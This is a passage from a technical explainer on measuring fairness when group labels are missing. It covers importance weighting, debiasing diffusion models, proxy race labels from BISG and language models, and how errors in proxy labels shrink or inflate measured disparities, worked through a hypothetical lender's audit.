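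Rhodes and colleagues solve this by building a chain of intermediate datasets between p and q, for example by blending pairs of records in gradually changing proportions. Neighbouring datasets are hard to tell apart, so classifiers can estimate the ratio between them well, and multiplying these ratios gives the ratio between p and q. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each classifier trains only on two neighbouring datasets but then has to score records from anywhere in the chain, and proposes a single classifier that sorts records among several datasets at once. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed the same mismatch, but it caused no problems in their experiments.

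### Weights that change with the noise level

Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset* that weights can also fail when the true gap between the two datasets is small. They trained an image generator on 40,000 face photographs from the FFHQ collection, 80% of them of women, with a balanced reference set of 5,000. The correct weights, which are the density ratios, are 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men. But the classifier was so overconfident that more than 75% of the 40,000 images got a weight below 0.01, and the generator learned almost nothing from them.

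They attribute this to the density chasm, which grows worse with small samples and high-dimensional data. Since both datasets came from one collection, the classifier was probably memorizing details of individual photographs. Choi and colleagues reported a loss close to the optimum, but only when the reference set was as large as the biased dataset. The lender could guard against memorization by splitting the records into parts and calculating the weights for each part with a classifier trained on the others.

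Kim, Na and colleagues address the problem for diffusion models, which learn from images with varying amounts of random noise added and generate new images by removing noise step by step. Noise makes the two datasets more alike, so the ratio between their densities is easier to estimate accurately. The researchers therefore train a classifier that takes the noise level as an input, which gives each image a different weight at each level. In a two-dimensional example with known ratios, the total error across noise levels was 39.1% of the error from using a single fixed weight.

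They use the ratio in two places. The training loss for a noisy image x at noise level t is

w_t(x) × ‖ s(x, t) − d(x) − ∇log w_t(x) ‖²

where s(x, t) is the score that the model predicts and d(x) is the usual training target, which points back toward the original image. The last term is a correction, equal to the score of the reference data minus the score of the biased data, and it moves the target from one to the other. Kim, Na and colleagues prove that, with exact ratios, this loss has the same solution as training on unlimited reference data.

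Most of the improvement comes from the correction. One experiment used 500 reference images and a version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in which some classes were much rarer than others. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Training without weights or the correction gave an FID of 12.99, the noise-dependent weights alone gave 13.27, the correction alone gave 11.62, and both together gave 11.51. The weights alone don't help because they change how much each noisy image counts but not what the model should predict for it. For the same reason, weights based on x can't change the lender's estimate of who repays in the north.

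The next table gives FID for four ways of training, with balanced images as the standard of comparison.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 reference images | CIFAR-10, 5,000 reference images | FFHQ 80% women, 500 reference images | FFHQ 90% women, 500 reference images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference images only | 16.47 | 5.19 | 12.69 | 12.69 |
| All images, equal weights | 12.99 | 7.35 | 7.29 | 8.59 |
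| Fixed weights | 15.79 | 4.28 | 11.30 | 11.68 |
| Noise-dependent weights and correction | 11.51 | 4.06 | 7.10 | 8.06 |

Fixed weights were worse than no weights with 500 reference images and helped only when the reference set was larger. The same team also ran Choi and colleagues' original method, which uses an older type of generator, on CIFAR-10. With 500 reference images, its FID was 260, compared with 42 for the same generator without weights. With 5,000, it was still worse than the unweighted generator.

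On CelebA, with its natural imbalance and a reference set 5% as large, the researchers also counted how many generated images fell into each group. Women without black hair made up 42.8% of the images after ordinary training, 34.6% with fixed weights and 31.0% with the new method, when the target was 25%. The new method therefore removed about two thirds of the excess seen with ordinary training. It made training about 30% slower per batch but did not slow image generation.

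### Steering instead of reweighting

Reweighting requires access to the training data and a new round of training. Much of the recent work on image generators instead steers a finished diffusion model while it produces each image. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) pushes each image in the direction that increases

Σ_a P(a | x) × (target share of a) / (model's own share of a)

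where a is an attribute such as gender. This is the same average of group weights as before, with the model's output in place of the private data. It has the same limit, since it can only balance attributes that are visible in the image, and it needs a classifier for each attribute.

d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, do without labels and reference images. A user describes each group in a sentence, such as "a photo of a young person", and a model that compares images with text measures how close each unfinished image is to each description. The method assigns the images in a batch to groups in the target proportions, choosing the assignment that requires the least change, and steers each one toward its group. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, this reduced the gap between actual and target shares from between 0.56 and 0.75 to about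 0.20 for gender, age and race. DiffLens, a method that uses labelled images, did better on gender and age, at about 0.05 on each, but worse on race, at 0.40.

Steering can't produce what the model has barely learned. d'Audiffret and colleagues found that male nurses remained rare with steering. Kim, Na and colleagues had some success by further training Stable Diffusion on about 50 reference images, after which it generated a male nurse.

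None of this helps a lender, whose model makes decisions about people rather than generating them, so weights remain the relevant method for tables of records. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) applies density ratios to biased transaction data for Japanese labor statistics. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) combines medical-style trials with other data. It starts from the same formula as Choi and colleagues, then adjusts the weights until the averages of chosen features match in the two datasets, exactly or within a set tolerance. The lender could use this to make average income and age match the reference set even if its classifier is imperfect. It could not match on group, because the private records don't include it.

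## Training a classifier to predict each record's group

Importance weights can rebalance training, but the lender can't use them to count how many people in B it approved. For that it needs a proxy label for each private record, which comes from an attribute classifier trained on reference records with group labels. Training the classifier is routine. Adapting it from reference data that is 50% B to private data that is 10% B, and measuring how often it is wrong there, is harder. A later section covers whether the lender may legally guess people's groups.

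### Training and calibrating

The lender has only 500 labelled reference records from each group, so setting many aside for testing would leave too few for training. It therefore splits the data into fifths, as in the within-group test, and predicts group membership for each fifth with a model trained on the other four. It then trains the final classifier on all 1,000 records.

The lender uses these held-out predictions to check calibration, as it did with the dataset classifier. Classifiers often fail this check because they are overconfident, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes, and Platt scaling can often correct this. With more than two groups, each needs its own check, because a small group's errors barely affect an average.

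The same predictions give the confusion matrix, a table of how often records of each true group receive each predicted group. If the classifier is right for 90% of 500 reference records in each group, that figure is accurate to within about 2.6 percentage points, but only for people like those in the reference set.

### Correcting for different group shares

If the classifier is equally good on the private records, it produces these labels:

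| Records | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, 500 in A | 450 | 50 |
| Reference, 500 in B | 50 | 450 |
| Private, 9,000 in A | 8,100 | 900 |
| Private, 1,000 in B | 100 | 900 |

The classifier labels 1,800 private records as B, but only 900 of them are in B. On the reference data, 90% of its B labels were correct. Its accuracy within each group is the same on both datasets, but A is nine times the size of B in the private data, so the 10% of A that it mislabels is as many records as the 90% of B that it labels correctly.

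The lender can work back from the flagged share to the true one. The flagged share is 0.90 × (B's share) + 0.10 × (A's share), which rearranges to

B's share = (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%

The 0.10 in the numerator is the error rate in A, and the denominator is the sum of the two groups' accuracy rates minus 1. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) give the version for any number of groups in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. The expected counts of predicted labels equal the confusion matrix multiplied by the true counts, so with five groups the lender solves five equations instead of one.

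This correction is more sensitive to errors when the classifier is weak. If the classifier were right for only 60% of each group, the denominator would be 0.2, and a 1-point error in the flagged share would become a 5-point error in B's share. The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same in both datasets. If the classifier mislabelled 20% of the private records in A instead of 10%, it would flag 2,700 records, and the formula would give 21% as B's share.

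Each record's probability needs a correction too, because the classifier learned from data in which half the people were in B. For a record with features x,

p_private(B | x) = 0.2 × p(B | x) / [0.2 × p(B | x) + 1.8 × p(A | x)]

where p(B | x) and p(A | x) are the classifier's calibrated probabilities. The factor 0.2 is B's private share divided by its reference share (10%/50%), and 1.8 is the same ratio for A (90%/50%). A probability of 0.9 becomes 0.5, which matches the table, where half of the flagged records belong to B. A probability of 0.1 becomes 0.012, which also matches, since 100 of the 8,200 unflagged records are in B.

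Overconfidence does more damage after this step. If the classifier gave the flagged records 0.99 when 0.9 was correct, the formula would return 0.92, and the lender would trust labels that are wrong half the time. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) showed in simulated data that a calibrated classifier loses its calibration when the group shares change, and that correcting with estimated shares restores it almost as well as correcting with the true ones.

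The lender can also estimate B's share from the probabilities alone. If the classifier gives every flagged record 0.9 and every other record 0.1, the 10,000 probabilities average 24%. The lender then adjusts each probability to a 24% share and averages again, which gives 16%. The next round gives 13%, and the estimates settle at 10%. This procedure finds the share that makes the private data most likely. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that the search can't get stuck on a wrong local peak. In its tests, a well-calibrated classifier adjusted this way beat two methods that retrain the classifier with importance weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reports still better results in most cases with its own method.

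### BISG, the same calculation with census tables

BISG replaces the trained classifier with published tables. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, write the probability that a person with surname s who lives in place g belongs to group r as

P(r | s, g) = [P(r | g) × P(r | s) / P(r)] / Σ_r′ [P(r′ | g) × P(r′ | s) / P(r′)]

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, which makes up 30% of the neighborhood and 10% of the country. The term for B is 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.2, and the term for A is 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.47. The probability of B is 1.2/1.67, or 72%.

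This is the previous correction, applied to neighborhoods instead of datasets. The surname table gives a probability for a country that is 10% B, and the formula adjusts it for a neighborhood that is 30% B. The adjustment is valid only under the same within-group condition, which here means that surname and place are independent within each group, so people in B have the same mix of surnames wherever they live.

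The assumption that surname and location are independent within a group is often false. Dasanaike and Imai point out that the formula treats Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese Americans as one group, although they tend to have different surnames and live in different places. Xin and colleagues add that relatives who share a surname may live near each other.

The tables also omit rare surnames. The 2020 census release lists only the 156,620 surnames that at least 100 people have, which cover about 90% of the population. For people with other surnames, standard BISG uses only the neighborhood's group shares. In the Florida and North Carolina voter files, this affects 16 to 18% of Asian voters and 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6 to 11% of white voters.

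To fill the gap, Dasanaike and Imai followed the procedure above with voter files as the reference data, training a neural network on the full names of two million voters from Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina who had reported their own race. They then tested it on voters in North Carolina and Florida. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, the average error in estimating the Hispanic share of a census tract (a small census area) was 12.2 points with standard BISG and 3.0 with the network. In Florida the error fell less, from 8.1 points to 5.3. Dasanaike and Imai say that the different racial make-up of the training states limited the gains, particularly for Hispanic voters in Florida.

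### Checking the labels on private records

To learn whether the 90% rates hold for its own customers, the lender has to draw private records at random, find out the true groups and compare. The number of people it needs from each group is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected accuracy in that group, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To pin down a 90% rate to within 3 points, it needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 people. A less accurate classifier needs more, about 896 people for a rate of 70%.

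Only one in ten randomly drawn records belongs to someone from B, so finding 384 people from B takes about 3,840 draws. Since B has only 1,000 members in the private data, a standard correction for small populations reduces this to 278 people and 2,780 draws. The 1,000 records that the lender labelled to test its reference set include about 100 people from B, enough for a margin of error of 6 points. Drawing only from the flagged records would be quicker but would miss everyone in B whom the classifier failed to flag.

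The estimate of B's share depends more on the classifier's accuracy for A than for B. If the lender measured the accuracy for B as 87% instead of 90%, its estimate would rise from 10% to 10.4%. The same error for A would lower it to 6.5%. Fortunately, a random sample includes many people from A, which makes the accuracy for A easier to measure.

*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) estimates error rates without labelling anyone. It takes the equation for the flagged share and solves for the unknown error rates, using known group shares in many places. Suppose B makes up 5% of one neighborhood and 40% of another, and the classifier flags 14% and 42% of the records there. Both results fit only if it flags 90% of B and 10% of A. This works if the rates are the same everywhere and the lender's customers in each neighborhood have the same group mix as the residents. A lender that once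 turned away people from B can't assume that its customers match the residents.

The researchers tried this on lists of typical surnames for four racial groups and compared the results with the races that Florida voters had reported. Their estimates of the share of each group with a surname on its list were off by at most 6 percentage points. Their estimates of the share of people on each list who belonged to the group were off by up to 16 points.

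### Small groups, mixed categories and overall accuracy

The classifier in the example labels 9,000 of the 10,000 private records correctly, but so would a program that labelled everyone A. Overall accuracy mostly depends on how well a classifier does on the largest group, so here it doesn't show whether the classifier is useful.

The share of a group's labels that are correct falls further as the group gets smaller. If B had 100 members instead of 1,000, a classifier that was right for 90% of each group would label 90 of them as B along with 990 people from A, so only 8% of its B labels would be right. Training on equal numbers from each group doesn't prevent this, because the groups are still unequal in the population the classifier is applied to. Chasalow and colleagues saw the same effect in Florida with surname lists written by a language model. Among voters with a surname on the White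 list, 71% were white, but only 17% of those with a surname on the Asian list were Asian, partly because most Florida voters named Lee, which is on the Asian list, are white or Black.

Mixed categories are also hard to predict because people in a category such as "other" or "multiracial" may have no features in common. Name-based labels for "other" voters in North Carolina were right only 20% of the time. Groups with similar names are also easy to confuse. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to sort Lebanese voters into seven religious sects by name. It correctly classified 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but only 12% of Roman Catholics, below the 14% expected from guessing.

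Overall accuracy can depend more on who is in the test sample than on which method is used. In Dasanaike's study, BISG was right for 84.5% of a sample of local officials, about 65% of whom were White, but for 68.2% of a Florida sample with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Some studies don't publish accuracy by group. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), for example, reports only average accuracy for its gender and ethnicity classifiers.

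Error rates can also vary within a group. Among Black voters in North Carolina, BISG's error rate rose from about 40% in the poorest areas to over 65% in the richest, because it treats living in a mostly white area as evidence of being white. A lender should therefore compare error rates across income bands too, especially since income affects who gets a loan.

### Labels, probabilities or abstention

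The lender can now give each record a single group, keep the probabilities, or leave uncertain records unlabelled.

Single labels are the simplest option and lose the most information. Every flagged record in the example has a 50% probability of belonging to B. If B's share were 9% instead of 10%, that probability would be 47%, and a lender that chose the more probable group each time would label nobody B. Chasalow and colleagues measured a milder form of this error in Florida. Assigning each voter to the most probable race under BISG overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

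Using the probabilities directly preserves the group totals. In the example, 1,800 × 0.5 plus 8,200 × 0.012 is about 1,000, the true size of B. If the software accepts only one label per record, the lender can draw each label at random according to the record's probabilities. This also produces about 1,000 B labels, but about 550 of them are wrong.

Leaving uncertain records unlabelled makes the remaining labels more accurate but removes more people from some groups than others. If the lender labelled only records whose most likely group had a probability of at least 80%, it would label all 8,200 unflagged records A and drop all 1,800 flagged ones, including 900 of the 1,000 people in B. A real classifier's probabilities would vary more, so some flagged people in B would stay, but mostly those whose features are most typical of B.

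Kenfack and colleagues choose the cut-off for excluding uncertain records by trial. They run the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off, average the probabilities, and compute the entropy, which for two groups runs from 0 (certain) to 0.69 (both groups equally likely). On a census income dataset, where the classifier was right 85% of the time, the best limit was 0.30, which requires a probability of about 91% for the predicted group. On a law school dataset, where it was right only 55% of the time, the best limit was 0.66, which requires a probability of only about 63%. The average entropy in that dataset was also 0.66, so even this loose limit excludes many records.

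### Labellers that need no reference data

Companies often use off-the-shelf models instead of training their own classifier. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* describes this as the industry's usual approach and gives Meta and Twitter as examples. Since about 2021, the available models have included general ones that can sort people into groups without any training for that task.

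For photographs, an image-text model compares each picture with captions such as "a photo of a Black woman" and picks the closest. The results by group are poor. In *D3G* (2025), which also gave the model generated images of varied people, accuracy across seven race categories ranged from 6% to 66%, while guessing would give 14%. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) used faces from FairFace to test six models that answer questions about pictures, and found accuracy close to zero for some racial groups. For age, *VLAgeBench* (2026) notes that results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and that GPT-4o had some difficulty with the youngest and oldest people.

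Training on labelled photographs helps a great deal. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained image-text model to recognize perceived race, and the model classified 87.3% of 20,000 held-out images correctly. It was most accurate on Latino and Middle Eastern people, at 91 to 92%, although both groups are scarce in the web collection the images came from, so a scarce group isn't necessarily hard to recognize. But the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, and a company's own photographs would probably be harder to classify.

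Language models do better with names. Dasanaike gave several of them the full name and county of each of 10,000 Florida voters, 2,500 from each group, and compared their answers with the voters' self-reported race. The table shows the percentage of each group that each method mislabelled.

| Group | BISG | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.2 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 29.9 |
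| Black | 51.2 | 18.3 | 27.8 | 56.9 |
| Hispanic | 11.2 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| Asian | 51.5 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 59.5 |

Even the best model here mislabelled more than twice as many Asian voters as White ones, though newer models may well have lower error rates. BISG was also at a disadvantage because it used only surname and county. With the same information, Gemini's overall accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 68.2% for BISG, so about half of Gemini's lead came from first and middle names. Accuracy also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 75.7 to 81.3% across six versions on a smaller sample.

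A language model's probabilities need the same checks as any other classifier's. Chasalow and colleagues asked the open model gpt-oss-120b how likely a person with each surname was to belong to each group, then combined these probabilities with neighborhood shares, as BISG does. For Black voters, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share was 4.0 points in Florida and 7.4 in North Carolina. Their own method, which asks a language model only for lists of typical surnames and calculates the probabilities from neighborhood data, had gaps of 2.0 and 3.3 points. For Asian and Hispanic voters, asking the model directly gave slightly better calibration than their method.

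Dasanaike advises checking any such model on a small hand-labelled sample before relying on it. He also trained a small open model on 1,200 Florida names that Gemini had labelled. On 300 other voters, it was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for Gemini and 76.2% for BISG. A lender could train a model like this on names from a public voter file and run it on its own computers, so no customer's name would have to leave the company.

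## How errors in proxy labels distort measured disparities

The lender now has a proxy label for each of its 10,000 private records, so it can compare approval rates between the groups. But some of the labels are wrong, so the measured gap can be half or several times the true gap, depending on whose records are mislabeled.

### Errors that shrink the gap

Suppose the lender's model approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a true gap of 20 points. As in the previous section, the attribute classifier correctly labels 90% of each group, so 100 of the 8,200 people it labels A and 900 of the 1,800 it labels B have the wrong label.

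Assume also that the errors are unrelated to the decision, meaning that within each group the classifier mislabels approved and rejected people equally often. The people with wrong labels then have the same approval rate as the rest of their true group, and the lender measures

labelled A: (8,100 × 50% + 100 × 30%) / 8,200 = 49.8%

labelled B: (900 × 50% + 900 × 30%) / 1,800 = 40.0%

The gap of 20 points reads as 9.8. To get the general formula, let r_A and r_B be the true approval rates, v_A the share of people labelled A who belong to A, and v_B the share of people labelled B who belong to B. The measured rates are v_A × r_A + (1 − v_A) × r_B for people labelled A, and v_B × r_B + (1 − v_B) × r_A for people labelled B. Subtracting one from the other gives

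measured gap = (v_A + v_B − 1) × true gap

For the lender, the factor is 0.988 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.488. The factor depends on group sizes as well as the classifier. If half of the private records belonged to B, the same classifier would give a factor of 0.8, and the measured gap would be 16 points.

The formula also works for equal opportunity, with the shares calculated only among people who repaid. Only 300 of these 4,800 people belong to B, so 37.5% of the B labels among them are right and the factor falls to 0.37. A 20-point gap in true-positive rates would be measured as 7.4 points.

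If the errors are unrelated to the decision, the lender can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap of 9.8 points by 0.488. It has to measure this factor on private records, because the factor calculated from the reference data, 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, would put the gap at only 12.2 points.

*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* proves that when errors in the proxy labels are unrelated to the decision, the measurement error is at most the true gap times the sum of the shares of wrong labels in the two groups. The paper advises trusting an uncorrected gap only if the proxy classifier is accurate and the true gap is small. This advice is hard to apply because people usually measure a gap when they suspect it is large.

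### Errors that enlarge the gap

The same researchers trained several models on COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to predict reoffending, and inferred each defendant's race from their last name. Some models with a true demographic parity gap above 0.10 had a measured gap of 0.02. Random forests also had smaller measured gaps than decision trees, although their true gaps were larger. Errors unrelated to the models' decisions would have shrunk every gap by the same factor and left the order unchanged, so some of the errors must have been related to those decisions.

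This could easily happen at the lender. The classifier mislabels some people in A because they resemble people in B, perhaps in having low incomes or living in the same neighborhoods, and the model may well turn them down for the same reasons. Suppose the approval rates are as follows, with the number of people in brackets.

| True group | Labelled A | Labelled B | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
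| A | 53.3% (8,100) | 20.0% (900) | 50% |
| B | 60.0% (100) | 26.7% (900) | 30% |
| Both | 53.4% (8,200) | 23.3% (1,800) | 48% |

The true gap is still 20 points, but the lender now measures 30.1. Dividing by 0.488 raises the estimate to 61.7 points, which is impossible here because B's approval rate would have to be below zero.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A rich neighborhood has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. An auditor who labels everyone with their neighborhood's majority group would measure 100% and 0%.

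One proposed alternative is to weight people by their probabilities of belonging to each group instead of giving them single labels. Everyone in the rich neighborhood then counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B, and the estimated gap is 40 points, which is correct. This works because approval doesn't depend on group within each neighborhood. In another example, approval does depend on group because the lender slightly favors B in both neighborhoods. The true gap is 10 points, but single labels give 46 and weighting by probability gives 18.4.

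Probabilities can also understate a gap. In the lender's original example, with unrelated errors, a person labelled B counts half toward each group, and the estimated gap is 7.8 points, even lower than the 9.8 from single labels.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' self-reported race. They estimated race from census tract alone. Single labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while probabilities understated them. The overstatement generally grew as they required more certainty before assigning a label. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. They warn against concluding that a low cut-off is better, because its smaller error came from two opposite biases that happened to offset each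 other.

Such errors can have large consequences. US regulators used BISG estimates in a case against the auto lender Ally that led to a $98 million settlement, and critics cited studies in which the method exaggerated disparities.

### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately, using 1,851,858 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race and lived in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters. They assigned each voter the average monthly premium that a price-comparison website listed for the voter's ZIP code, age group and gender. Every premium was for the same hypothetical driver, who had a clean record, good credit, minimum coverage and a 2017 Honda Accord. The researchers then inferred each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and assigned each voter to the most probable group.

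The paper's accuracy figure for each group is the share of people labeled as members who actually are. The share of each group's members that the method correctly identifies, calculated here from the paper's table of counts, is often quite different.

| Group | Share of labels that are right | Share of the group found |
|---|---|---|
| White | 86.1% | 91.0% |
| Black | 73.9% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 74.0% | 79.5% |
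| Asian | 66.7% | 56.9% |
| Other | 20.0% | 13.4% |

The method missed more than a third of Black voters and labelled most of those it missed as White. The next table shows, in dollars, how much more each group pays per month than White voters.

| Group | Reported race | Label mixing alone | Proxy race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.655 | 1.712 | 3.421 |
| Hispanic | 3.546 | 2.524 | 3.323 |
| Asian | 2.041 | 1.677 | 1.765 |
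| Other | 2.533 | 1.330 | 2.928 |

The middle column shows the gaps between proxy labels after each voter's premium is replaced with the average for the voter's reported group. Everyone in a group then has the same premium, so labelling errors within a group can't be related to premiums and the gaps can only shrink. About 22% of the people labelled Black are White, so those labelled Black pay an average of only $2.08 more than White voters. The people labelled White include many Black voters and pay an average of $0.37 more than White voters. The difference is the $1.71 in the table.

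With the original premiums, the measured Black–White gap is $3.42, twice the gap from mixing alone and 29% above the true gap. The measured gap is too large because the labels and the premiums both depend on ZIP code. The method tends to label White people in heavily Black areas as Black and Black people in heavily White areas as White. If premiums are higher in heavily Black areas, the group labelled Black gains people with high premiums and loses people with low ones.

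Xin and colleagues checked this by comparing how many people in each ZIP code the method labelled Black with how many reported being Black. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond its proportional share, the difference shifted by about 22 people toward too many Black labels. (They define the difference the other way round, but their intercepts match this reading.) The part of the labelling error that a ZIP code's racial mix did not explain also correlated with the part of premiums that race did not explain, even after they controlled for local income, poverty and unemployment.

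Even with controls, the proxy overstated the Black–White gap by about 30%. Controlling for age and gender, the gap was $2.55 by reported race and $3.26 by proxy race. Also controlling for the three economic measures, the figures were $1.74 and $2.27.

These premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and gender, so they are more closely tied to the address than a real customer's price would be. Errors might therefore enlarge the gap less in a real audit. The size of this error matters in practice because Colorado's insurance regulator proposed in 2023 that life insurers test their decisions with the same labelling method and a similar regression.

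### Errors larger than the gains they measure

A highly accurate classifier can still give misleading counts. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, hired crowd workers to label about 9,000 faces from each of two image generators. Of the faces from one generator, StyleGAN2, 64.2% were women. A classifier with about 97% accuracy put the share at 61.0%, a relative error of 4.98%. It correctly identified 94.7% of the women and 98.3% of the men, so it mislabeled more women as men than men as women.

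Their correction, CLEAM, applies the group-share formula from the previous section and adds a confidence interval:

(0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 + 0.983 − 1) = 0.638

The correction cut the error to 0.62%. With a weaker classifier, about 86% accurate, it cut the error from 17.13% to 0.93%. It assumes that the classifier's accuracy rates on real photographs also hold for generated ones, and Teo and colleagues found the two sets of rates were close.

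They point out that the 4.98% error is larger than several published improvements in fairness. By their calculation, Choi and colleagues' weighting method improved the share by 2.35%, and two later methods improved on it by only 0.32% and 0.75%. These improvements may still be real. If researchers use one classifier to count the faces from two generators, its errors move both counts in the same direction, and the difference between them shrinks by only 7%.

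But the ranking can be wrong when both generators are close to balanced. This classifier would count 48.2% women from a perfectly balanced generator and 50.0% from one that produced 51.9%, so the less balanced generator would look more balanced.

Errors in classifying the larger group distort the estimate most, as they did for the lender's estimate of B's share. Teo and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion with the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", and 18.6% of the resulting images showed women. A classifier that recognized 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men gave an estimate of 20.3%, and correcting for its errors brought this to 18.7%.

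### Why the data may not settle the question

The lender has to know whether errors in the proxy labels are related to the decision to correct a measured gap. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show that two separate datasets usually aren't enough to determine this, however large, because the private data links features to decisions and the reference data links features to groups, but neither links groups to decisions.

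Consider the 1,800 people labelled B in the original example. The lender knows that 900 of them belong to B and that its model approved 720 of them. It doesn't know how far these two sets of people overlap. Perhaps all 720 approved people belong to B, or perhaps none do. In general, if n people share the same label, b of them belong to B and the model approved a of them, then the number of approved people from B lies between

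max(0, a + b − n) and min(a, b)

The model approved 4,080 of the 8,200 people labelled A. Of those 8,200, 100 belong to B, and the model could have approved anywhere from none to all of these 100. Across both labels, it approved between 0 and 820 of B's 1,000 members. It approved 4,800 people overall, so A's approval rate is between 44.2% and 53.3%. The true gap could be anything from 53.3 points in A's favor to 37.8 points in B's favor.

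The table shows how this range narrows as the classifier improves. In every row, the true gap is 20 points and the errors are unrelated to the decision, though the lender doesn't know this.

| Accuracy in each group | Gap from single labels | Gap from probabilities | Possible true gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.8 | 7.8 | −37.8 to 53.3 |
| 95% | 13.5 | 12.1 | −8.9 to 46.7 |
| 99% | 18.3 | 17.9 | 14.2 to 25.3 |

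Only the last row shows which group the model favors. Even these ranges are too narrow in practice, because they treat the group shares behind each label as known exactly. Kallus and colleagues provide confidence intervals that also account for the uncertainty from limited samples. Their ranges were quite wide when they used income and location to stand in for race in mortgage data. The ranges were narrow in a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data predicted race well.

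The data determine the gap in two cases, when the features identify each person's group, so that no labels are wrong, and when they determine the decision. A lender auditing its own model can arrange the second case by giving the attribute classifier all of the model's input features. Chen and colleagues point out that the model's decisions are a function of these features, so two people with identical features get the same decision whatever their groups. If the classifier's probabilities are also right for every combination of these features, the probability-weighted gap is the true gap.

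This condition is hard to meet because the reference data must contain every feature the model uses. The probabilities must also be calibrated separately among approved and rejected people, not just overall. In the original example, the approved people's probabilities of belonging to B add up to 410, but 300 of them are actually members, so the estimate was only 7.8 points.

The method also doesn't extend to equal opportunity. Features don't fully determine who repays, so the reference data would also need to include repayment, or the lender would have to assume that people with identical features repay at the same rate in both groups.

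### Narrowing the range

Ramineni and colleagues apply the same approach to a bank's records and census tables. They list every combination of the missing figures that fits both datasets and calculate the gap for each. In 25,000 simulated cases, the resulting range always contained the true gap, but it was 0.569 wide on average.

They also suggest estimating the gap as the average of all the possible gaps, since this was off by only 0.002 on average. That average error is small because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but the error in a single case was typically about 15 points. The method has covered only three yes-or-no variables so far, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

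A wide range of possible values can still be useful if it lies entirely on one side of a threshold, because an auditor could then act without knowing the exact value. Ramineni and colleagues tested an income model on census data and measured the ratio of women's rate of positive predictions to men's. Every possible ratio was below 0.8, the level below which US employment regulators may suspect discrimination.

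Labelling some private records helps far more. The lender can compare approval rates among the 1,000 random records that it labelled to test its reference set, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. This estimate doesn't use proxy labels, so it requires no assumption about their errors, and its margin of error is much narrower than the range from −37.8 to 53.3.

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) combines a small labelled sample with probabilities for everyone else. It uses two estimates, the probability-weighted gap and the slope from a regression of the decision on the probability of belonging to B. The slope measures how far the approval rate would fall as that probability rose from 0 to 1. In the original example, the approval rate falls from 49.8% to 40% as the probability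 rises from 0.012 to 0.5, so the slope is 20 points, while the weighted gap is 7.8.

They prove that the true gap lies between the two estimates if these statements are both true on average, or if the reverse of both is true:

- Among people with the same probability of belonging to B, the model approves those in B less often than those in A.
- Within each group, the model approves people less often the higher their probability of belonging to B.

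Weighting outcomes by each person's estimated probability of group membership misses any difference between groups among people with the same probability. The measured disparity is therefore too small when that difference runs in the same direction as the true disparity. Regressing outcomes on the probability attributes differences within a group to group membership. It makes the disparity look too large when, within each group, people with a higher probability of belonging to the disadvantaged group also have worse outcomes.

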